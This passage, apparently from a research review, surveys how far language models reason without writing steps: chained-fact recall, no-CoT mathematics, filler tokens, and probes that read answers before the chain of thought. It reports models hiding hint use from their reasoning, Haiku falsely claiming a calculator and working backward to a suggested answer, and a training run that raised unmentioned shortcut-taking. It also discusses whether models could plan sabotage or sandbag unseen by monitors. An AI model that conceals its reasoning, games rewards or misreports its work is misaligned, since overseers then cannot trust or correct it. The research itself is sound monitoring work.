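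To test this, they built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They discarded questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing. For example, if a model replied "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is", its answer to the full question would be weak evidence that it had followed both steps. They then compared questions that each model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

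They looked for the bridge entity by copying a hidden state into an unrelated prompt that leads the model to name and describe whatever the state represents. At the last word of the song's title, this method recovered the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered correctly. The final answer usually appeared later, at the end of the prompt. The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity and the final answer first became readable.

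| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, question answered correctly | Bridge entity, question failed | Final answer, question answered correctly | Final answer, question failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
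| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The bridge entity comes before the answer in every row, as expected if the model takes the hops in order. The evidence that a late bridge entity causes the failures is weaker. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later when the model failed, but the delay was two layers or more only in the two Llama 3 models. In a third to two-thirds of the failures, the correct answer was readable at the end of the prompt, even though the model gave a different one. Some models apparently reached the right answer but didn't output it, much as Leela discarded some of its winning moves.

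A second experiment tests the explanation more directly. Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and ran the rest of the pass again. This lets the model reuse layers that had already run to look up the second fact. The change corrected the answers to between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position.

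These figures are upper limits, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, and an 80-layer model has 3,160. Nobody could know in advance which pair to use, and with so many attempts, some successes may have little to do with the bridge entity being resolved late. The experiment shows that the knowledge needed for the second hop was often available to the model, and that more passes through the same layers could help the model use it. This account assumes that models resolve hops in the order of their layers, which *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) treats as an open question.

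### Early tests on real-world facts

The first tests of chained recall gave mixed results. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that models' success depended heavily on the kind of question. Balesni and colleagues describe this result as inconclusive evidence for two-hop reasoning. A large part of the problem was that models could use shortcuts. A model's training text may include a sentence that states the answer to the whole question, and this is hard to rule out because the text runs to trillions of words.

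SOCRATES, a set of questions from late 2024, tries to exclude such cases by leaving out questions whose first and last entities may have appeared together in training text. It then measures how often a model can combine the two facts in a question, counting only questions for which the model knows both facts separately. The best models combined them about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year.

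Whether the models of 2024 could take two hops therefore depended on the question. Biran and colleagues' account provides one possible explanation. A person's name often indicates their country, so a model may represent the country within a few layers and have enough layers left for the second hop. Finding a birth year requires a more specific lookup. Countries also appear in far more texts than any one year does, so models get more practice using them as a starting point. But countries are also easier to guess, and the filtering may not have removed every shortcut.

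### Joining two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on statements about 693 fictional couples. In one couple, Russ was married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. No text on the internet links this Russ to Showing, so a model has to combine the two facts to answer reliably.

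For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn to combine facts in general. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 different wordings. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they were no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also measure the probability of the correct city, which was about the same as for a city picked at random from the other answers, so there was no sign of even partial success.

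The first version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse". It seemed to be good news for anyone who monitors written reasoning.

The order in which the layers store the two facts does not explain the failure. If a model stored facts at random depths, the first fact would lie below the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also put the facts in the right order in Llama 3 8B, by training the marriages into roughly the first 12 of its 32 layers and the birthplaces into the next 12, and the model still failed. In another experiment, they rewarded the model for representing the spouse at layer 10 when it read a two-hop question. It learned to do this for the couples in its training questions but not for new ones, and its answers did not improve.

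They suspect that the model represents Hay in two incompatible ways. From "Russ is married to Hay", it learns a representation for producing the word "Hay". From "Hay was born in Showing", it learns to look up a birthplace when it reads "Hay". Writing "Hay" down turns the first representation into the second, because the word becomes part of the model's input. If the model doesn't write the word, it has to look up the birthplace from the first representation, which it never learned to do.

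### When the models succeeded

Three changes to the setup produced better results. In the first, each couple's two facts always appeared in the same training document. Llama 3 8B then answered some of the two-hop questions without writing out intermediate steps. This is weak evidence of chained recall. As Balesni and colleagues point out, a model trained on a document that mentions both Russ and Showing can learn to associate them directly, and then it can answer without recalling Hay.

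In the second case, Llama 3 8B had no special training. The prompt mixed the facts about one couple with facts about ten others, and the model again answered some of the questions correctly. It didn't have to recall anything, because it could retrieve both facts from the prompt through attention.

In the third, only the first fact was invented. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B about 20 facts at a time that linked fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked about the real thing without naming it, for example who created this person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it succeeded only where it knew both facts, it joined them in roughly

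20 / 65 ≈ 31%

of the cases where it could have.

That rate is modest, but a shortcut can't explain it, because no training text connects Nadia Hassan-Virtanen with the creator of Scala. The current version of the paper therefore concludes that language models are "undeniably capable" of two-hop reasoning in their hidden states. The original failure still stands, but it now seems specific to certain invented knowledge rather than a general limit on what models can do in one pass.

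Balesni and colleagues were surprised by the difference and leave it unexplained. Models may learn to use an entity as a bridge only after it has appeared in many contexts in their training data. Scala appears in a vast number of texts, some of which mention it only indirectly, while each fictional spouse appeared in a few dozen near-identical examples. Results from small networks are broadly consistent with this. Yao and colleagues' transformer learned to answer new two-hop questions only after training on half of all the possible ones.

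### Two and three hops over familiar facts

A later test uses facts that models learned in ordinary training, but combines them in ways that hardly any text would. Most of its questions use a number from one fact to look up an unrelated fact. One asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

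| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which give the model more positions to compute at but no useful information. Without the added numbers, Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Every model was at or near chance on four hops. Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5.

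The test has better controls than most. Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score below 5%. The questions avoid descriptions that practically name their subject, such as "the 17th US president", because a model may link the phrase to Andrew Johnson without a real lookup. Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the separate facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning, so missing knowledge doesn't explain its failures when it had to answer at once.

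The Gemini result is less certain because the model might have reasoned in text that the service didn't return. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its written reasoning, so the tester began the model's reply for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The tester estimates a little under a 10% chance that something like hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores. The four-hop results are evidence against this, because a model that was writing out its steps in hidden text should have been able to answer four-hop questions too.

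Gemini's accuracy fell from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop questions, or about 57% of its earlier level. If the fourth hop carried the same risk of error as the third, Gemini should have answered about 19% of the four-hop questions correctly, but it did much worse. One would expect this larger drop if the model runs out of layers, although the four-hop questions may also have included more obscure facts.

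### Recalling in parallel and recalling in sequence

The same tester compared questions that need several independent facts with questions in which each fact depends on the one before. In one question of the first kind, the model had to add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Because these facts are independent, a model can recall both at the same depth and then add them. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered this question correctly in all 128 attempts.

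A harder question asks for the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is easier than the first one, but the model then has to look up the element with that number. Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 80% of the time with the added numbers and 20% without them.

The pattern held on larger sets of questions. Opus 4.5 answered 85.7% of the sums correctly but only 7.3% of the questions that asked for the element with that atomic number. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy dropped from 89.0% to 36.0%. These models easily name an element from its number when that is the whole question, so the difficulty must have come from having to finish the sum before starting to look for the element.

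This comparison is more relevant to planning than the number of facts a model can handle, because considering five possible chess moves side by side is different from looking five moves ahead. The tests suggest that a model can do a lot of hidden work in parallel, but that each step that has to wait for another makes the task much harder.

The number of hops a model can manage also depends on how easily it recalls each fact. When two-hop questions were limited to better-known facts, Opus 4's accuracy rose to 52%, from 31% on the full set. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, possibly because it knew the award winners in the full set unusually well, though the tester has little confidence in that explanation. Saying that a model "can take two hops" is therefore only a rough summary for one kind of knowledge.

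### Facts already in the prompt

Trivia questions are an odd proxy for planning, because a model planning how to finish a task usually has the relevant information in its instructions or in files it has read. Balesni and colleagues make this point about the cases that worry safety researchers most, such as a model working out how its evaluators will test it. The necessary facts might be in the prompt or be much easier to recall than a minor biographical detail, so recall tests may underestimate what a model could do.

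Models do much better when they don't have to recall the facts. In another version of the n-hop test, the prompt contained tables with every fact the model might need, such as a list of years and Nobel Prize winners. When the prompt also repeated the question and tables, Opus 4.5 answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. With the tables, each hop only requires finding a matching entry, so the test is close to the graph tasks that researchers gave to small transformers. This performance is probably better than the model would manage with information that it has to interpret.

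Models don't acquire even this ability easily. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on up to 1 trillion tokens of general text. The researchers gave the models three people's birth years, said that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of the second group. No model reliably did better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. Different wordings and several changes to the architecture didn't help.

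Llama 3 8B is about the same size, and in Balesni and colleagues' experiment it had some success with facts about 11 couples in the prompt. It had trained on many times more text and then on following instructions. The comparison is loose because the questions differ, but it suggests that a model's size doesn't reliably predict how many hidden steps it can take. More training can produce an ability that barely appears in a model with the same architecture and less training.

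### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, does far better than earlier models. One tester wrote 24 questions and put each of them at least 20 times to Astra and to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, telling them to answer immediately. OpenAI's system reported no written reasoning in any of the 540 responses from either model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question, and often much better.

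Four of the questions form a series. Each asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions differ in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
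| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birthplace" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

The first version takes about three steps: recall the inventor, count the letters, and find the element. Each later version adds a step at the beginning, so the last takes about six. The tester estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

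All four versions have the same answer, so they test one chain at four lengths, and another chain might give different results. Astra may also skip steps, since few capitals have airports named after inventors and a model could guess the airport without following the river. But if Astra usually did that, the way the question identifies the city shouldn't matter much, and accuracy fell from 100% to 20%. That drop is good evidence that the early steps affect the answer and that Astra was not writing them out in hidden text.

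*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (CoT stands for chain of thought) reports that in a run on September 7, 2026, Astra answered all 1,000 questions of an "n-hop lookup" task correctly, with chains of up to ten hops and no written reasoning. The post doesn't say whether the model had to recall the facts or could find them in the prompt, and the results for Opus 4.5 show how much this matters. Ten lookups in a supplied list would be a lot of serial work for one pass, but would not show that Astra can chain ten facts from memory.

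The tester who wrote the 24 questions suspects that Astra improved so much because of its reported looped design. This would fit Biran and colleagues' results well. When they moved a late hidden state back to an earlier layer, they gave the model a second chance to look up facts stored there, and a looped model gets that chance in every pass. It could find the bridge entity late in the first loop and still use it in the second. Looping could then add several hops without a large increase in total depth.

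The explanation is plausible but untested. According to the tester, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. Astra and Sol presumably also differ in size and training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of looping. Researchers could learn more by training two open models on the same data, one that loops and one with the same total depth but no reused layers. If the looped model were much better at chained recall but about equal on single facts, the number of layers in a pass would be a poor measure of how much hidden reasoning a model can do.

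## Behavioral tests: mathematics answered without written steps

Solving a mathematics problem is somewhat closer to planning than answering a question that chains facts, because the solver usually has to find the steps rather than being given them in the question. As in the earlier tests, the model must begin its reply with the answer.

### How long a problem models can solve at once

The tester who compared models on two-hop and three-hop questions also assembled 907 competition problems, most of them fairly easy. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, a contest for American middle-school students, and most of the others came from Hungarian high-school contests. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025.

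| What Opus 4.5 could do before answering | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| Read the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem | 51% |
| Read the problem five times | 51% |
| Write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning | 91% |

Written reasoning therefore doubled the score. The true gap is probably a little larger, because the tester thinks more than 2% of the answer key is wrong.

The percentage of problems a model solves depends on how hard the problems are, so the tester also measured a time horizon, the length of problem, in human working time, that a model solves half the time. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical student who had qualified for the AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students. With each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those it had rated at three to four minutes. Nobody timed any students, so the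 minutes are rough. But the model's accuracy fell steadily as the estimated time rose, so the estimates seem to track difficulty.

The tester couldn't fit a meaningful horizon for GPT-3.5 or two small Claude models, Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5, because the set contained too few problems that take less than half a minute. Their horizons are presumably shorter than that, so horizons have grown from seconds to minutes, though some of this difference comes from comparing small models with a large one.

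Opus 4.5 solves nearly all of these problems when it can write out its reasoning, so they can't be used to measure how far its horizon then extends. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos Preview's horizon with and without written reasoning. It found the horizon "much higher" with written reasoning, but published no figures and redacted a footnote to the passage to protect intellectual property.

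In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the model's results on mathematics without written steps as part of its case that the model probably can't work out complex sabotage plans unseen. That inference is reasonable for plans that need long chains of reasoning but weaker for simple misbehavior, and the Mythos report acknowledges that subtly underperforming on purpose may not take much sequential reasoning. The Opus figures may also understate what the best models can now do, since GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor at chained questions.

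### How Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates

Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model reaches an answer so quickly. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Haiku follows two paths at the same time, instead of adding the last digits, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, as children learn to do. One path estimates the size of the sum. The other uses only the last digits, and features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 promote answers that end in 5.

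Neither path is enough by itself. If the first gives an estimate of 92 that could be off by up to four, the answer could be any number from 88 to 96. Of those, only 95 also ends in 5.

To evaluate (4 + 5) * 3, the model has to find the sum before it can multiply. Haiku first arrives at 9, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and then uses it to get 27. The 9 is an intermediate result, like Texas in the question about Dallas.

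### Filler tokens and repeated problems

The numbers from 1 to 300 in the table are what researchers call filler tokens. They contain no information about the problem, but adding them raised Opus 4.5's score by six percentage points. Researchers who tested filler tokens in 2023 on commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 found no benefit. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to use strings of dots in place of written steps. The networks learned this only when trained specifically for it, on examples whose steps could be computed in parallel. The researchers cautioned that larger commercial models might still come to benefit from filler.

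Later models did, apparently without anyone training them for it. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 leading models on three artificial reasoning tasks. Many improved, by up to 13 percentage points, but the tokens that helped differed from model to model.

The benefit comes from having the extra tokens there, and hardly depends on what the prompt says about them. The usual prompt mentions extra space to process the problem, which the model might take as a hint to try harder. To check this, the tester varied the explanation given to Opus 4.5. The model scored 51.1% with the usual explanation, 50.4% with no explanation, and 51.1% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens". Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting.

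Repeating the problem helps about as much in the strongest models and more reliably in weaker ones. The earliest model in the competition test to gain measurably from it was Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024. Repetition may have a further advantage, which a typical contest problem illustrates:

*A bag contains red and blue marbles. If you draw two without replacement, the probability that both are red is 1/5, and the probability that both are blue is also 1/5. How many marbles are in the bag?*

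The two colors must be equally common, but a model can't infer this until it reaches the second 1/5, so the hidden states at earlier words can't reflect it. When the model reads the problem again, it can use this inference from the first word onward.

For models that can use it, repetition lengthens the time horizon by a factor of about 1.3, a modest gain compared with what written reasoning adds. The gain also doesn't keep growing, because very long filler often lowers accuracy.

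### What models compute at the filler positions

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the hidden states of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as the models processed filler. The table shows each model's accuracy without filler and with its best reported filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
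| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give one letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations use random numbers and meaningless variable names. In one example, ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and the model has to compute 3da − 79. Starting from 51, the successive values are 102, 81, 243 and 164.

Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if the model uses the filler positions to work on the question. Scrambled sequences of numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones. With filler, the position that produces the answer attended much less to the question and more to the filler, and the filler positions attended to the question.

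The researchers read the hidden states by feeding them into the model's output step, skipping the layers in between. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled facts, the first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

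Brauer and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these values. They took pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value (81 in the example) and copied the stored states at 100 dots from the first problem to the second. The first problem's answer rose from about 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of possible outputs for the second problem. The model changed its answer 35% of the time but gave the first problem's answer only 6% of the time. The dots therefore carry part of the calculation but don't control the result alone, presumably because the model can still read the original numbers in the question.

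A more precise test used sums of two numbers that the model had to recall. Copying only the 12 filler positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler, while copying the other 41 had little effect. This is strong evidence that the model does different parts of the work at different dots, although the dots all look the same.

People don't normally add filler to prompts, so it matters whether models can produce it themselves. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to write out its reasoning, produced filler in 71% of attempts when the researchers told it not to reason in words and showed it examples. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and to 46% with 25 counting tokens.

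How models acquired this ability is unclear. Baherwani and colleagues tried to teach it to Qwen3-235B through reinforcement learning and through training on examples. Reinforcement learning made the model much more likely to write some fillers than others, but neither method produced a benefit that lasted into testing.

### Why filler does not make a pass deeper

Each extra token gives the model another position at which to run all its layers. To find out whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, for example, the model can check different triples at different positions, because no check depends on another, and then combine the results in a later layer.

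A calculation in which each step needs the previous result gains much less from dots. A result can get from the last layer back to the first only through a written token, and a dot carries no result because the next token is a dot whatever the model has computed.

For a model with 40 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives a depth of 2,920 steps for a text of 200 tokens and 2,960 steps, or 1.4% more, when filler lengthens the text to 500 tokens. If the model wrote 300 tokens of reasoning instead, it could go through all 40 layers up to 300 more times, each time starting from what it had just written. Anthropic accordingly says that any reasoning its models do over filler must be "almost strictly parallel".

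The equations seem to contradict this, because they gained the most from filler even though their steps form a chain. But DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of them without filler, so the chain can fit into one pass. A step such as 3 × 81 also has parts that the model can compute in parallel, as Haiku did with its addition. The extra positions probably make each step more reliable without adding more steps.

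The hidden states support this account. Without filler, the five values of the chain appeared in successively deeper layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of depth but were spread over the dots. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one task. The results on chained questions are also consistent with this account, since filler nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions but left every model at or near chance on four-hop questions.

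### Calculation, recall or search

A model may also answer at once because it has seen the problem before. On well-known contests, including past AIME problems, Opus 4.5 solved 80% to 90% of problems without written steps, and it did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones. If it had been working out the answers, its accuracy should have fallen on harder problems, so it had probably memorized many of the answers. The tester therefore switched to more obscure contests, where accuracy did fall with difficulty. Most of those problems are probably in the training data too, but usually not right next to their answers.

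The random equations are better evidence of calculation, because the model can't have memorized their answers and the intermediate values affect its output. Solving them still involves some recall, since Haiku has presumably memorized that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and uses that fact as one step of the calculation. A model can solve a problem it has never seen by combining several memorized facts in the right order.

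For most contest problems, the model's method is harder to identify. A student would probably solve the marble problem with an equation. A model might do the same, or it might recall that three marbles of each color give 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5. It could instead try several totals in parallel, find that 4 marbles give 1/6, 6 give 1/5 and 8 give 3/14, and pick the total that fits. Only this last method would be search, and all three give the same answer, 6.

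None of these experiments shows a model searching in this way. Filler could help such a search by giving each candidate its own position, but the benefit could equally come from more reliable arithmetic. The competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and the tester couldn't rule out that filler helps only with that. Brauer and colleagues looked for the values on the correct path, so their main readouts would not have identified candidates that the model tried and rejected. Researchers could look for rejected candidates in problems like the one about marbles, where the wrong candidates are known in advance. If 4 and 8 appeared at the dots along with 6, and suppressing 6 made the model switch to 4 or 8, that would be much stronger evidence of search than a correct answer.

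## Studies of hidden computation during written reasoning

In the tests on chained facts and mathematics, models had to answer before writing anything. Normally, current models write out their reasoning first, and they still run a full forward pass for every token of it. Their hidden states could therefore contain more than the step they are writing. The text and the hidden computation could be related in three ways:

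- The text carries the computation. The model doesn't have the answer until it has written the steps, because each step uses earlier ones.
- The text reports or justifies a result that the model reached before it started writing.
- Both happen at once, on different parts of the task. A model might settle on a method without writing anything, for example, and then need the text for the arithmetic.

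The table shows what each would lead us to expect in an experiment.

| Relation | Probing for the answer before the text | Removing the text | Putting a mistake into the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text carries the computation | Close to chance | Answer often changes | Answer follows the mistake |
| Text justifies an earlier result | Accurate | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| Both, on different parts | Accurate on some questions | Answer changes on some questions | Varies |

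The claim that a model does some of its reasoning internally and some in the text can fit almost any result unless it specifies which parts stay hidden. An obvious candidate is a rule based on difficulty, where a model can do a part of the task before writing if that part fits into one forward pass, and otherwise has to use the text.

The same written reasoning can derive an answer in one model and justify an answer already known in another, so reading the text is not enough to tell these cases apart. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to justify answers it already had. They put the correct answer into each prompt, asked for plausible reasoning that led to it, and trained the model to imitate unchanged reasoning from their ordinary training data.

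### Working backward from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with its internal computation. One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph shows Haiku computing the square root of 64 to get 8, which matches its written reasoning.

Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which Haiku can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing. The researchers couldn't rule out computation that the graph misses, such as favoring digits that are common in cosines.

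They then told Haiku that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the answer exactly 4. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or the division, Haiku became less likely to write 0.8. When they suggested other answers, Haiku always produced steps that led to the new suggestion. On the square root, wrong suggestions caused some second-guessing, but Haiku always reached the correct answer.

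Haiku planned backward here, as it did with rhymes, but the plan was very short because the prompt supplied the target and working back from it took one division. The graph doesn't show why Haiku attended to the suggestion at all. The researchers say the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about what they would find.

### Answers that probes can read before the reasoning starts

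In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied many questions instead of single prompts. They used five small models of an older kind, which follow instructions but have no special training in reasoning. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering yes-or-no questions. One task was to spot anachronisms, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. The researchers trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer from only its hidden state at the last token before the reasoning.

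The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer "yes" than to a random one it will answer "no", so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns show the results when the researchers replaced the reasoning behind 50 correct answers per task, first with dots and then with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer.

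| Task | Accuracy without → with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87% → 88% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Acceptable behavior | 90% → 89% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausible sports statements | 78% → 89% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65% → 90% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. This fits the idea that models solve easier problems internally and rely more on writing for harder ones. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

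On anachronisms, Gemma didn't need the written reasoning to answer, yet it changed its answer in 70% of cases when the reasoning contained a mistake. The early answer is therefore provisional, and the written reasoning can change it. On sports, the probe was very accurate, but removing the reasoning changed half of the answers. A probe can apparently predict the answer well even when the model can't yet give it reliably. The probe may be detecting a general impression that something is implausible. Cox and colleagues interpret their probes similarly. When they converted the probe directions into words, some of the clearest results were words such as "impossible" and "inappropriate".

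They also steered the models toward the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than steering in random directions, and the text sometimes changed to fit. In one case, the model supported its new answer by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. In others, the model stated correct premises and drew a conclusion that contradicted them. But in a random sample of 200 such responses, 108 contained false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so the steering often damaged the reasoning. The researchers also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so some answers may have changed without any effect on an earlier belief.

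The same experiments gave weaker results on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model trained to reason. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and steering hardly changed any answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models rely more on what they write because reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers. But they tested only one reasoning model, and the steering method may not work well on it.

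Reasoning models may still make some choices early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, such as a search engine, in some cases with high confidence before the model had written any reasoning. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the model often wrote a rationalization of the new choice instead of resisting it. Whether a request needs a tool is often clear from the request itself, so an early decision doesn't require much hidden deliberation. The wide range of reversal rates makes it hard to say how firmly a typical model has decided.

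### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole text in two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

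- a probe read the hidden states up to that point
- the researchers cut off the reasoning and made the model answer at once
- another language model read the text so far and judged whether it indicated an answer

On the easier questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text could identify the answer only later. On the hard questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's, with zero meaning that the two improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easier set and 0.012 on the hard one. For GPT-OSS, the contrast between the sets was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227.

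These results are good evidence that models often write more than they need to on easy questions. Stopping once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, compared with 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. The results are weaker evidence that the model had already chosen its answer, because asking a model to answer immediately can itself cause it to look up the answer in the few passes before it replies.

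Even in easy cases, the text sometimes reflects real changes in the model's computation. Models sometimes backtrack or write that they have just realized something. Boppana and colleagues found such passages almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, but their results were inconsistent on whether the shift happened at the same moment as the passage.

Smaller models seem to depend more on the written reasoning. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, a probe had more difficulty reading the answer at the start of the reasoning than in the full model, and in those with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy rose only late. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found something similar in the 7-billion-parameter version. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a probe identified the letter of the final answer 29.4% of the time, hardly better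 than the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5% only at the end.

The same experiment showed that the probe had learned to detect which option the model was about to name. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would not end up choosing, the probe picked that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30% of the time. This problem with probes could make some early answers look more settled than they are. It can't fully explain the results for the larger models, because forced answering, which doesn't use a probe, gave similar results.

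*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tested the opposite extreme, that the words don't matter and the model uses the tokens only as room for hidden computation, as with filler. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning with text of similar length that it had written for a different question. The original answer became less probable in every model tested, and they concluded that the models were not reasoning invisibly. The result shows that the words matter, but reasoning about the wrong question may also mislead a model that could have answered without any text, as the planted mistakes misled Gemma on anachronisms. Filler of the same length would be a fairer comparison.

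### Hints and shortcuts that the text leaves out

Models can also leave out the reason for an answer. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and looked for cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases the hint had probably influenced the model, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about one time in four, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). Cox and colleagues cite a rate below 20% from the same study. The rate presumably depends on which models and hints one includes.

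These omissions are a serious problem for anyone who treats written reasoning as a full explanation, but they are poor evidence of hidden planning, because a hint supplies the answer and leaves the model little to work out. As in Haiku's cosine example, the model may only need to write steps that lead to the given answer.

Training can make omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a good grade without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

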